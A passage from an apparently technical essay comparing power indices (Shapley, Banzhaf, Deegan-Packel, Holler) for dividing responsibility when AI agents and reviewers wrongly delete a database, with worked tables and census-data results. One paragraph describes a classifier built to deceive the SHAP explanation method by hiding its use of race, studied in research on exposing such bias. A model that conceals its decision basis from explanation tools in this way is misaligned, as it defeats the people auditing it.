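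They find surprisingly little argument for the strong version beyond the intuition that irrelevant acts don't belong in a cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie also argued that minimal conditions help us discover causal regularities, but he knew that a claim about what caused one particular event need not imply any regularity.

Braham and van Hees object to the strong version using the committee example on which the running case is based. Holler's index ranks component 1 last, even though component 1 can do anything a reviewer can do towards the deletion and can also bring the deletion about alone. Any winning coalition without component 1 still wins if component 1 replaces one of its reviewers. Braham and van Hees therefore adopt the weak version.

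A defender of the strong version could object that component 1 sent only one order, so counting {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and eight more coalitions seems to count the same contribution eleven times. But Holler's index is open to the same objection, since it counts reviewer 2's single approval three times, once for each trio. Both indices count hypothetical situations built from the acts that occurred, not physical events, so the useful question is what we can learn from the additional situations.

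### Holler's reply

Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, answers Braham and van Hees by reversing their example. He supposes that the five members have polluted a lake and asks which of them could have kept it clean. In the running case, this means using the dual game, which lists the sets of components that could have prevented the deletion.

Saving the database requires correct behaviour from component 1 and at least two reviewers. Each minimal preventing set therefore consists of component 1 and one of the six pairs of reviewers. Component 1 belongs to all six sets and each reviewer to three, which makes 18 memberships. Holler's index now gives component 1 6/18, or 1/3, and each reviewer 3/18, or 1/6. Deegan-Packel gives the same shares because all six sets have three members.

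| Index | Component 1, causing | Each reviewer, causing | Component 1, preventing | Each reviewer, preventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3/5 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 11/23 | 3/23 | 11/23 | 3/23 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Holler | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Holler concludes that the odd result may come from asking the wrong question. The game that describes polluting the lake is improper, meaning that two coalitions with no member in common can both win, while the game that describes keeping it clean is proper. Holler suggests treating the index as an indicator of such features of a decision rule. He leaves open which index is the right measure of causation.

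In the running case, the index works as a warning, because the deletion does have two separate routes and a designer should know that. But a designer can also find this out directly by checking whether two coalitions with no common member can each delete the database. An investigator who has to divide a bill needs a measure, so a warning is not enough.

Shapley and Banzhaf give the same shares in both games because the coalitions match up one to one. A component is critical in a causing coalition exactly when it is critical in the preventing set formed by adding it to the components outside that coalition. For example, reviewer 2 is critical in {2, 3, 4}, which leaves out components 1 and 5. If only 1 and 5 behave correctly, the database is lost, but if reviewer 2 does too, it is saved. The matching pairs small coalitions with large ones, but Shapley gives the two in each pair the same weight.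 *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Shapley and Banzhaf indices always satisfy duality, meaning that they give the same shares in both games, and that Deegan-Packel and Holler can violate it.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The two games describe the same five errors under the same rule. "Three approvals are enough without component 1" and "saving the database takes component 1 and two reviewers" are parts of that rule, and each game's list of coalitions determines the other's. This counts against the argument that the shares should depend on the description because morality and law often treat acts differently from omissions and a reviewer's job is to prevent harm. If the reviewers had a special duty to prevent deletions, that would be a reason to blame them more, but describing the harm as a failure of prevention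 lowers each reviewer's share under Holler's index from 3/13 to 1/6.

The dependence would also be awkward in a dispute over money. If the deletion cost $90,000, component 1's operator would owe about $6,900 under Holler's index for helping to cause it, but $30,000 for failing to prevent it. Each operator would argue for the description under which it owed less, and nobody could tell from logs or reruns which description was correct.

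Always using the preventing sets would not solve the problem. In a different system, the deletion requires an order from component 1 and approval from at least two of the four reviewers, and all five err again. Component 1 passes the but-for test, because the database would have survived without its order. Either component 1 or any three reviewers could have prevented the deletion, so the minimal preventing sets are {1} and the four sets of three reviewers. Holler's index for prevention therefore gives component 1 a share of 1/13, which is the result the change of description was meant to avoid.

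Létoffé and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem, which we can read as a harm that requires agent 1's order and confirmation either from agent 2 alone or from agents 3 and 4 together. The minimal causing coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The minimal preventing sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Scaled to sum to one, the shares are:

| Index | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 and 4, each |
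|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, either way | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf, either way | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Deegan-Packel, causing | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Deegan-Packel, preventing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Holler, causing | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Holler, preventing | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Only agent 1's order was necessary for the harm. When we count preventing sets, the Deegan-Packel index ranks agent 1 equal to agent 2, and the Holler index ranks it below agent 2. The causing coalitions give the more plausible ranking in this example, but the preventing sets do in the running case. Anyone who uses these two indices would have to choose between the descriptions case by case, probably by looking at which shares seem reasonable.

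Holler also sets aside who did what because he assumes that votes are secret and holds that causality may attach to members' resources, such as their voting power. On this view, even someone who voted against a decision can share in causing it. Parliaments sometimes vote in secret, but a system of AI agents usually leaves a log, so an investigator can limit the count to acts that occurred.

### The ten coalitions behind the gap

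Widgrén (2002), in *On the Probablistic Relationship between the Public Good Index and the Normalized*, splits the normalised Banzhaf index into two parts, one of which is Holler's index. As Holler presents it, the formula is:

$$\beta_i = (1-\pi)\,h_i + \pi\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_i$ is component $i$'s normalised Banzhaf share and $h_i$ is its Holler share. A component holds one critical position for each coalition in which it is critical. The symbol $\pi$ denotes the fraction of critical positions that lie in non-minimal coalitions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is component $i$'s share of those positions.

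In the running case, 13 of the 23 critical positions lie in minimal coalitions. The other ten lie in the coalitions that combine component 1 with one reviewer (four of them) or two reviewers (six). Only component 1 is critical in these ten, so $\pi$ is 10/23, $\varepsilon_1$ is 1, and $\varepsilon_i$ is 0 for every reviewer. The formula gives:

$$\beta_1 = \tfrac{13}{23}\cdot\tfrac{1}{13} + \tfrac{10}{23}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{11}{23}, \qquad \beta_2 = \tfrac{13}{23}\cdot\tfrac{3}{13} + \tfrac{10}{23}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{23}$$

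The whole gap between the two indices therefore comes from ten coalitions. In a committee of identical reviewers with no component 1, every coalition with a critical member is minimal, so $\pi$ is 0 and the indices agree.

Widgrén connects the second part of the formula with "a special type of luck". Holler also attributes winning coalitions with surplus members to luck or ideology, and therefore leaves them out when measuring power. Leaving them out may suit what Machover describes as power in the sense of an expected payoff, since a surplus partner can reduce what the others receive. But in {1, 2}, reviewer 2's approval doesn't make component 1's order less decisive.

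The ten coalitions also contain information that {1} doesn't. Component 1 is critical in {1, 2} only because reviewer 2 could not have deleted the database alone, and in {1, 2, 3} only because reviewers 2 and 3 could not have done so together. The number of such coalitions shows how much the reviewers needed one another. The table varies the number of approvals that would be enough to delete the database without component 1, which can delete it alone in every version. All five components err in each version, and the last four columns show component 1's share.

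| Approvals needed | Coalitions in which component 1 is critical | Shapley | Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | Holler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 5/17 | 1/7 | 1/13 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/5 | 11/23 | 1/5 | 1/13 |
| 4 | 15 | 4/5 | 15/19 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

If one approval is enough, all five components have the same power and every index gives each of them 1/5. As more approvals are required, component 1's share rises steadily under Shapley and Banzhaf, but under Holler it falls and then returns to 1/5. Holler's index therefore gives component 1 the same share whether each reviewer could have deleted the database alone or all four had to approve.

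Deegan-Packel does better in the last row, where it divides the harm equally between two routes and gives component 1 a share of 1/2. Some people will find this more reasonable than Shapley's 4/5. But component 1's share under Deegan-Packel also falls before it rises.

### The case for Deegan-Packel in machine learning

Researchers have had a similar debate about how to score a classifier's inputs to explain its decisions. According to Biradar and colleagues, Anupam Datta and colleagues argued for Shapley values in 2016, but suggested in an appendix that the Deegan-Packel index might fit causality better.

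The Deegan-Packel index is attractive because of its connection with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A component's degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest preventing set that contains it. Deegan-Packel, applied to preventing sets, scores each minimal set as one divided by its size if it contains the component and zero if it doesn't, then averages the scores.

In the running case, the degree of responsibility is 1/3 for all five components. Deegan-Packel also gives component 1 a share of 1/3, because it belongs to all six preventing sets, but gives each reviewer only 1/6, because a reviewer belongs to half of them. These shares add up to one. The two measures can also differ when everyone has the same role. After an 11–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, but their Deegan-Packel share is 1/11, because each voter belongs to only 6/11 of the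 minimal sets.

Biradar and colleagues support the minimal-set approach by proving that the minimal sets of inputs whose change could reverse a decision together form a necessary and sufficient condition for it. There may be too many of these sets to show a user, so Biradar and colleagues propose summarising them in a score for each input. They consider the Shapley and Banzhaf indices less suitable for this because both also use sets that are not minimal.

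The theorem shows that the minimal coalitions determine the whole game, but not how to weigh them. The Shapley and Banzhaf shares also follow from them. The same paper contains a good counterexample to its own preferred approach. Input 1 can change the outcome alone in one game, but in another it needs any one of inputs 2, 3 and 4. Without its constant factor, the Deegan-Packel score for input 1 is 1 in the first game and 3/2 in the second, although input 1 seems more important in the first.

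To correct this, Biradar and colleagues also consider indices that count every coalition with at least one critical member, including Shapley, Banzhaf and an index that R. J. Johnston proposed in 1978. Johnston's index divides one point equally among the critical members of each such coalition. In the running case, it counts the 11 coalitions in which only component 1 is critical and the four trios of reviewers, so component 1 gets 11/15 and each reviewer gets 1/15. Like Deegan-Packel, it splits credit within a coalition, but without excluding every coalition that has surplus members.

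*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same indices to minimal sufficient sets, the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. These sets correspond to minimal winning coalitions. The change matters to anyone borrowing the method because it can change the shares. In the running case, the earlier paper's version of Deegan-Packel gives component 1 twice a reviewer's share, while the later version gives each of the five components 1/5.

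Biradar, Izza and colleagues also prove that no index can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null-player condition while always summing to one. Suppose, for example, that {1} is the only minimal coalition. Component 1 must then get the full total of one. If {2} becomes a second minimal coalition, component 1's minimal coalitions are unchanged, so minimal monotonicity keeps its score at one. By symmetry component 2 also gets one, and the total is two. Scaling the Deegan-Packel or Holler scores into shares must therefore break minimal monotonicity.

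### A test on census data

Biradar and colleagues also used their census experiment to test how well the indices rank inputs. They trained a decision tree of depth five on about 30,000 records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It classified 84% of test records correctly.

The table gives the share of the 1,000 people for whom changing the highest-ranked inputs could reverse the prediction, and the share for whom keeping those inputs fixed guaranteed it. The "best possible" row shows how often at least one set of the same size would have passed each test. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between each index's scores and the Shapley values.

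| Index | Average similarity to Shapley | Changing the top input can reverse the prediction | The top three inputs guarantee the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler | 0.80 | 30.5% | 40.3% |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.95 | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.96 | 98.0% | 80.4% |
| Shapley | 1 | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Banzhaf | 0.99 | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Best possible | – | 98.0% | 86.2% |

For 980 of the 1,000 people, at least one input could have reversed the prediction alone. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices ranked such an input first in all 980 cases. Holler's index did so in only 305, because it often gave higher scores to inputs that belonged to many larger sets. Component 1 ranks last under Holler's index in the running case for a similar reason, so that result is not peculiar to one invented committee.

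Deegan-Packel did much better than Holler but slightly worse than Shapley, even though the test used the same sense of "cause" as the paper's argument for minimal sets. The degree of responsibility had a small lead when the researchers tried to reverse predictions using the top two inputs (99.5%, against 98.9% for Shapley). The researchers attribute this lead to lucky tie-breaking, since the measure gives many inputs the same score.

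The experiment is a limited guide to incidents involving agents. It used one small tree in which a single input was nearly always decisive, whereas in the running case no component is decisive alone when all five err. The test also scores an index on whether it ranks the right inputs highest, which gives little evidence about whether a share of 40% is fairer than one of 20%.

Biradar and colleagues do find one advantage of Deegan-Packel. For one person in the data, marital status belonged to three minimal sets of two inputs each, while age belonged to two sets of two and one set of three. Deegan-Packel ranked marital status higher because its sets were smaller on average, Banzhaf ranked age higher, and Shapley ranked them equally. If we care only about the sets that an input belongs to, Deegan-Packel's ranking is the natural one. Shapley and Banzhaf also depend on the minimal sets that exclude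 the input, because those sets affect how often the input is decisive.

They see another advantage when they remove two rules from the classifier in their loan example. The applicant's age then belongs to two minimal sets instead of three. Its unscaled Deegan-Packel score falls from 0.187 to 0.125, but its Shapley value rises from 0.417 to 0.666. The fall seems more sensible if the score is a count of causes. But this advantage disappears if the scores have to divide a fixed total. When we scale the Deegan-Packel scores to sum to one, age's share also rises, from 3/8 to 1/2, because the bank balance no longer matters.

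### Scores for irrelevant inputs

A more serious complaint is that SHAP, a popular software method that scores a classifier's inputs with the Shapley formula, can give a nonzero score to an input that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. This seems to contradict the theorem proved at the start of this section, that the Shapley index can't do this in a simple game.

Létoffé and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating the index from the value function, the rule that assigns a value to each set of inputs. SHAP's value function is the classifier's average output when the inputs in the set keep their actual values and the others vary. These averages don't form a simple game. If the value is instead 1 when the set guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, the same Shapley formula gives every irrelevant input a score of zero.

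An example with two components shows the difference. Suppose that a database is lost if an agent orders its deletion or if a safety lock is off. In the actual incident, the agent gave the order and the lock was on. The order alone guaranteed the loss, and the lock belonged to no minimal sufficient set. Now suppose that the order and the lock could each have gone either way with equal probability:

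| What we keep as it was | Average chance of loss | Is the loss guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 | no |
| the order | 1 | yes |
| the lock being on | 1/2 | no |
| both | 1 | yes |

The Shapley formula assigns 3/8 to the order and −1/8 to the lock when it uses the averages, and 1 to the order and 0 to the lock when it uses the yes-or-no values. The lock's score of −1/8 correctly measures its effect on risk, because having the lock on lowered the chance of a loss from 3/4 to 1/2. But the score is wrong as a measure of what caused this loss, since the order would have destroyed the database whether the lock was on or off.

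Létoffé and colleagues also examined a milder change to the value function, which uses the average probability that the classifier repeats its actual decision. Scores then no longer depend on the numbers used to label the classes, but irrelevant inputs can still receive nonzero scores.

The same distinction limits how strongly an experiment by Biradar, Izza and colleagues supports minimal sets. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida to test a classifier designed to deceive SHAP. The classifier predicted the risk label from race when a record looked genuine, and from harmless invented inputs when a record looked artificial. SHAP, which relies heavily on artificial records, ranked race first for only 41.6% of test records. The Deegan-Packel and Holler indices did so for 86.7%, and the degree of responsibility for 94.6%.

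This shows that minimal sufficient sets can reveal a bias that SHAP hides. But the comparison changed both the index and the value function, so it can't show that Deegan-Packel or Holler is better than Shapley. The experiment did not include Shapley shares computed from the same sufficient sets, which would have been positive for exactly the same inputs.

Investigators of AI incidents face the same choice of value function. If they replace agents with random substitutes and average the results over many reruns, their numbers resemble SHAP values. A component that made no difference to the actual incident may then get a share of responsibility because it usually affects the outcome. Investigators should check whether the value function describes the incident or the system's general behaviour before they blame the index for an implausible share.

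### When a component can prevent the harm

The equivalence proof depends on the rule that adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Biradar and colleagues warn that without this condition, minimal sets are not well defined and indices based on them become meaningless. In the earlier example of three agents flipping the same safety switch, every member of the three-agent coalition is critical, which ought to make the coalition minimal. Yet each agent could also have caused the harm alone, so the coalition contains smaller winning ones.

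A protective filter raises the same problem in a more ordinary system. Add to the running case a filter that blocked component 1's order, so that the database was lost only because of the reviewers' approvals. Suppose that the investigator replaces absent components with nothing. Then {1} wins, because without the filter the order goes through, but {1, filter} loses. The coalition {1} has no smaller winning coalition inside it, so Deegan-Packel and Holler would count it as minimal. The results are:

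| Method | Component 1 | Filter | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, absent components replaced with nothing | 2/5 | −1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf (normalised), same baseline | 11/36 | −11/36 | 1/4 |
| Deegan-Packel, same baseline | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Holler, same baseline | 1/13 | 0 | 3/13 |
| Any of the four, counting only coalitions that guarantee the harm | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The indices no longer agree on which components are relevant, because two give the filter a negative share and the other two give it zero. All four also give component 1 a positive share of responsibility for a deletion that its blocked order did not cause. Component 1 may still be to blame for trying, but that is separate from whether it caused the deletion.

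In the last row, a coalition wins only if its members' acts guarantee the deletion whatever the other components do. Component 1's order fails this test because the filter could stop it, but any three approvals pass. This rule always satisfies the condition for a simple game, since specifying the acts of more components can't undo a guarantee. Biradar and colleagues get the same result for preventing sets by asking whether a set's members could reverse the outcome by acting differently.

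If the filter had wrongly let the order through, its lapse would count as an error like the others. Component 1's order would then guarantee the deletion only in combination with the lapse, so {1, filter} would be a minimal winning coalition alongside the four trios of reviewers. Shapley would assign 1/5 each to component 1 and the filter and 3/20 to each reviewer, while Deegan-Packel would assign 1/10 each to component 1 and the filter and 1/5 to each reviewer. Both indices would again count all six components as contributors but differ on which contributed most. Component 1's Shapley share would be a third of the 3/5 it had in the system without a filter, although it gave the same order.

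## Paradoxes and monotonicity failures, and how to check for them

An investigator can look for surprises like the filter's effect on component 1's share by changing one feature of the system, recomputing the shares, and checking whether they moved in a sensible direction. Voting theorists call the conditions behind such checks postulates and the violations paradoxes. Felsenthal and Machover's 1998 book *The Measurement of Voting Power* has a chapter on them. In their approach, as Machover explains it, a surprising result counts against an index only if nobody can find a satisfactory explanation for it.

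Some surprising results can be explained. Suppose three agents send 55, 35 and 10 thousand requests a minute to a server that fails at 51 thousand. Agent 1 brings the server down by itself, so agent 2 gets no share of the responsibility. If the agents had sent 50, 25 and 25 thousand instead, agent 2 would have sent fewer requests but received a positive share, because agent 1 would have needed help from one of the others. Voting theorists name results of this type after Fischer and Schotter, and Machover considers them perfectly reasonable.

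The conditions in the table are harder to explain away. "Fails" means that the index violates the condition in at least one system.

| Condition | Shapley | Banzhaf, normalised | Deegan-Packel | Holler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component that adds more toward a threshold never gets a smaller share than one that adds less | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| A component's share does not fall when it takes over another | passes | fails | fails | fails |
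| A component's share does not rise when it hands part of its contribution to another | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| A new component whose error every route needed leaves the ratios between the other shares unchanged | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Listing several components as one leaves the shares of the others unchanged | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Another erring reviewer leaves component 1's share unchanged | fails | fails | fails | fails |

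### Adding more and getting a smaller share

The first condition is local monotonicity. To test it, suppose five agents send the server 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 thousand requests a minute. The shares are:

| Agent | Requests (thousands) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | Holler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 27/60 (0.450) | 11/25 (0.440) | 18/60 (0.300) | 4/15 (0.267) |
| 2 | 20 | 12/60 (0.200) | 5/25 (0.200) | 9/60 (0.150) | 2/15 (0.133) |
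| 3, 4 and 5, each | 15 | 7/60 (0.117) | 3/25 (0.120) | 11/60 (0.183) | 3/15 (0.200) |

Under the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices, agent 2 gets a smaller share than agents that sent fewer requests. Agent 2 is critical in five coalitions and agent 3 in only three, but both indices count only minimal coalitions, in which every member is needed. Three of agent 2's coalitions consist of agents 1 and 2 and one smaller agent. These aren't minimal, because agents 1 and 2 already send 55 thousand requests together and the smaller agent is not needed. That leaves agent 2 with two minimal coalitions, while agent 3 has three.

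Holler uses the same numbers as votes and reports the objection. Felsenthal and Machover argued in 1995 that a larger voter can match or exceed any contribution a smaller one makes, and in 1998 they called indices that violate local monotonicity "pathological". Machover applies two tests to an index. The story behind it must be convincing, and its results must make sense. If the story were compelling enough, we would have to accept the results and explain why our intuition was wrong. In Machover's view, Holler's index fails both tests. In its story, each member of a coalition can enjoy a public good without leaving less for the others, so the members have no reason to exclude superfluous ones.

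Holler himself wrote in 1978 that such results cast doubt on the index. He later defended them on two grounds. First, we only use power indices because weights are a poor guide to power, so it is strange to judge an index by whether it follows the weights. This reply does not address the argument about what each agent can do, which is that agent 2 could replace agent 3 in any coalition that brings the server down, and the server would still fail.

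The second defence, which he also made with the polluted lake, is that a violation is a sign of a peculiarity in the decision rule, such as the two separate routes in the running case. The server case has the reverse peculiarity, because the agents can split into two groups, {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, that each send 50 thousand requests, too few to bring the server down. This kind of split may be a problem in a legislature, where it means deadlock, but it is no reason to redesign a server.

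The signal is also unreliable. Six agents that contribute 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 toward a threshold of 7 have neither peculiarity, since exactly one side of every split reaches the threshold. Holler's index still gives the first agent 3/17, less than the 4/17 it gives each of the next two. Conversely, if two agents can each delete a database alone, there are two separate routes, but each agent gets a half and no warning appears. In *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?*, Kurz partly agrees with Holler that the violation is a feature and thinks it should not disqualify the index. However, he has seen no convincing explanation of what the violation detects.

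### Checking systems without weights

Most groups of agents have no natural weights, so we need a more general condition, such as the one based on dominance in *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014). Component $i$ dominates component $j$ if replacing $j$ with $i$ never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The condition requires $i$'s share to be at least as large as $j$'s whenever $i$ dominates $j$. Component 1 dominates every reviewer. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Johnston indices always satisfy the condition.

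Sometimes neither component dominates the other. Suppose a deletion requires one of two planners and one of two executors. No set of weights can describe this rule, as Kurz shows with a family in which one parent and one child must agree on a weekend trip. Neither two planners nor two executors can complete the deletion by themselves. The condition therefore requires equal shares within each pair, but it allows any ratio between a planner's share and an executor's.

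Freixas and Kurz also identify systems in which the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices are monotonic. The simplest are uniform systems, where all minimal winning coalitions have the same size. Suppose $i$ dominates $j$, and a minimal winning coalition contains $j' but not $i$. Replacing $j$ with $i$ gives another winning coalition of the same size, which is also minimal because a uniform system has no smaller winning coalitions. Each minimal winning coalition that contains $j$ but not $i$ is therefore matched by one that contains $i$ but not $j$.

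A system in which any three of four reviewers can delete the database is uniform, because its minimal coalitions all have three members. The running case is not uniform, because its minimal coalitions have one or three members. But the minimal sets that could have prevented the deletion all have three members, which explains why Holler's index ranked component 1 first when he reversed the example to look at prevention. Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary for monotone shares, and it is rare. Of the 993,061,482 different weighted games with nine players, 20,079 are uniform.

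Calculations in *The cost of getting local monotonicity* show that Holler's index is also always monotone in weighted games with up to three players. The limit rises to four if two coalitions with no members in common can never both win, and to five if, in addition, one side always wins when the players split into two. Holler had hypothesized the five-player result.

### The price of monotone shares

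Mixing indices might keep some of the focus on minimal coalitions. Freixas and Kurz add $\alpha$ times a component's number of critical positions (Banzhaf's count) to $(1-\alpha)$ times the number of minimal coalitions it belongs to (Holler's count). They ask how large $\alpha$ must be for the mixture to be monotone.

In the running case, component 1 has 11 critical positions and one membership, and each reviewer has three of both. Component 1 does not fall behind if

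$$11\alpha + (1-\alpha) \geq 3,$$

so Banzhaf's count needs a weight of at least 1/5. But a mixture that works in one system may fail in another. If component 1 can cause the harm alone and so can any two of the others, the required weight is

$$\alpha \geq \frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

for $n$ components. That is 1/2 for five components and 7/9 for ten. Freixas and Kurz verified that no weighted game with up to ten players requires more. As the number of components grows, the required weight approaches one, so no fixed mixture is safe for systems of every size. Mixing Deegan-Packel with Johnston's index is cheaper at first, with a weight of 1/8 on Johnston for five components and at least 1/2 for ten, but this weight also approaches one.

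Kurz points out that in large games, an index such as Deegan-Packel or Holler gives a player either everything or at most about half, whereas Shapley and Banzhaf can give it any share between a half and one. Under Deegan-Packel and Holler, component 1 gets at most half in a game of any size unless {1} is the only minimal coalition. This is because if {1} is a minimal coalition, component 1 belongs to no other, and if it isn't, component 1 shares every minimal coalition it belongs to with at least one partner. Suppose component 1 can delete the database alone and the only other route needs all nine reviewers. If all ten err, component 1 gets 9/10 under Shapley and 511/520 under Banzhaf, but only 1/2 under Deegan-Packel and 1/10 under Holler. An investigator who thinks that one component bears most of the responsibility, but not all of it, cannot express this with Deegan-Packel or Holler.

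### Taking over another component

Felsenthal and Machover describe seven parties that contribute 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units toward a threshold of 11. The largest then takes over one of the small ones, so it contributes 7 units. In their version with polluters, the worst polluter takes over a lesser one and dumps the toxins of both, but pays a smaller fine than before.

That example shows the failure only in the normalised Banzhaf index, and a different one shows it in Deegan-Packel and Holler. Six reviewers have all approved a database deletion that requires any two approvals. One reviewer then takes over another and controls both approvals, so it can delete the database alone. The table shows the share assigned to the party that takes over the other.

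| Index | Seven parties: before | after | Six reviewers: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 11/21 (0.524) | 8/15 (0.533) | 1/6 (0.167) | 2/5 (0.400) |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 11/23 (0.478) | 17/36 (0.472) | 1/6 (0.167) | 5/17 (0.294) |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/3 (0.333) | 7/20 (0.350) | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/7 (0.143) |
| Holler | 1/4 (0.250) | 2/7 (0.286) | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/13 (0.077) |

Felsenthal and Machover blame the fall in the Banzhaf share on the attempt to divide responsibility into portions of a fixed total. Several parties can be critical in the same coalition, so their counts overlap and the total varies from system to system. Felsenthal and Machover prefer an absolute measure, the fraction of winning coalitions in which a component is critical, which they used to score the voters in their six-member committee. The sociologist James Coleman proposed this measure in 1971 as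 the power to prevent action. If every winning coalition is equally likely, it is the probability that the component could have prevented the harm when harm occurs. In the running case it is 11/21 for component 1 and 3/21 for each reviewer.

Coleman's measure also distinguishes cases in which the shares are identical. If three components all err, each gets a share of one third whether the harm required all three errors or only two. The measure gives each component 1 if the harm required all three and 1/2 if it required only two.

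In the takeover, the largest party scores 1 before and after, because the others cannot reach the threshold without it. The second party's score falls from 31/33 to 15/17, while each remaining small party's score rises from 1/33 to 1/17, because their joint route to the threshold now needs one fewer party. The total score rises slightly, so the largest party's share shrinks.

*A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* (2022), which concerns players who can no longer cooperate effectively, makes the same distinction between shares and absolute measures. Suppose a harm requires agent 1 and at least one of agents 2 and 3. Agent 1 is critical in three coalitions, and agents 2 and 3 are each critical in one, so agent 2's Banzhaf share is 1/5. If agents 2 and 3 can't work together, the coalition of all three is no longer possible. Agent 2 is still critical in one coalition, but its share rises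 to 1/4 because agent 1 is now critical in only two.

Felsenthal and Machover accept that an authority may need shares when it has to divide a fixed penalty, and they expect some odd results. But the fixed total can't fully explain those results, because Shapley shares also add up to one, and a component's Shapley share never falls when it takes over another component. Suppose component 1 takes over component 3, and consider any order of arrival in which component 1 was decisive. If we remove component 3 from the order and let component 1 bring both contributions, component 1 is still decisive, because those who arrive before it still lose without it and win with it. The merged component is therefore decisive at least as often as component 1 was. A similar argument shows that the absolute Banzhaf index doesn't fall either. A share can fall when we divide Banzhaf's counts by a total that the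 takeover has changed.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) accepts the condition that a merged bloc must have at least as much power as any one of its members had, but rejects the stronger condition that it must have at least as much as they had combined. If a harm needs three components, each gets a third of the responsibility. When two of them merge, the new component gets a half instead of two thirds, because the harm now needs two components with equal roles. This is acceptable in a measure of influence, but it gives two operators who share the bill for a harm a reason to present their agents as one.

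### Merging, splitting and counting acts

A takeover changes the parties themselves, whereas the table shows how far component 1's total share moves when only the description of the incident changes. The first two rows differ only in whether the four reviewers count as separate components or as one panel. In the third row, component 1 consists of a planner that writes the deletion order and an executor that runs it, and both are necessary. In the last row, component 1 sent its order twice, and the investigator counts the two orders separately although either would have been enough.

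| Description | Shapley | Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | Holler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | 0.600 | 0.478 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| Component 1 and a panel | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A planner, an executor and four reviewers | 0.400 | 0.379 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Two orders and four approvals | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.333 | 0.143 |

Shapley's share ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, so doing well on takeovers does not guarantee that it does well here. Deegan-Packel does better when we split component 1 into a planner and an executor, because the two divide the share that {1} received before.

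To solve part of this problem, Braham and van Hees propose computing the share of each act first, then adding up the shares of each agent's acts. In their example, three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish. Each firm gets a third of the responsibility. Firm 3 then transfers its business to firm 1, which now dumps two of the toxins. If we count firms, each of the two remaining firms gets half, although the same toxins entered the river. If we count toxins, firm 1 gets two thirds, the same as firms 1 and 3 had together.

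They extend this to quantities by dividing them into equal units. In the server case, we can treat each thousand requests as one act, so there are 100 identical acts. Any 51 are enough, so every index gives each act 1/100, and the agents get 35%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%. These shares are monotone, and an agent that takes over another component gains exactly that component's share.

The remedy can assign responsibility to an agent that could not have changed the outcome. Suppose firm 1 dumps 2 litres of a toxin, firm 2 dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. If the toxin is divided into half-litre units, firm 2 gets a fifth of the responsibility, even though it could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them. Braham and van Hees accept this because firm 2's toxin would have been necessary if firm 1 had dumped only half a litre. But someone who cares about what firm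 2 could have changed will prefer a share of zero.

Units must also correspond to something measurable in the world. Kaniovski and Kurz (2015), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, stress that infinitely many sets of weights describe the same winning coalitions. In the weighted version of the running case, component 1 could have three votes or 100 without changing which coalitions win. If votes were counted as acts, its share would be 3/7 with three votes and 100/104 with 100. Requests and litres don't have this problem because a log or an instrument can measure them.

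Counting acts also requires a rule for what counts as one act. Agents often retry a command automatically when they receive no confirmation. If a harmless retry counted as a separate act, it would raise component 1's Shapley share from 0.6 to 0.8, as the last row of the table shows. It seems better to count a command and its retries as one act unless the agent made a new decision each time.

### Adding a redundant reviewer

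Suppose that a fifth reviewer also wrongly approved the deletion, and that any three approvals are still enough. As with eight reviewers, component 1's share falls under every index although it has done nothing different:

| Index | Component 1, four reviewers | Component 1, five reviewers | Each reviewer, four | Each reviewer, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
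| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.478 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| Holler | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.231 | 0.194 |

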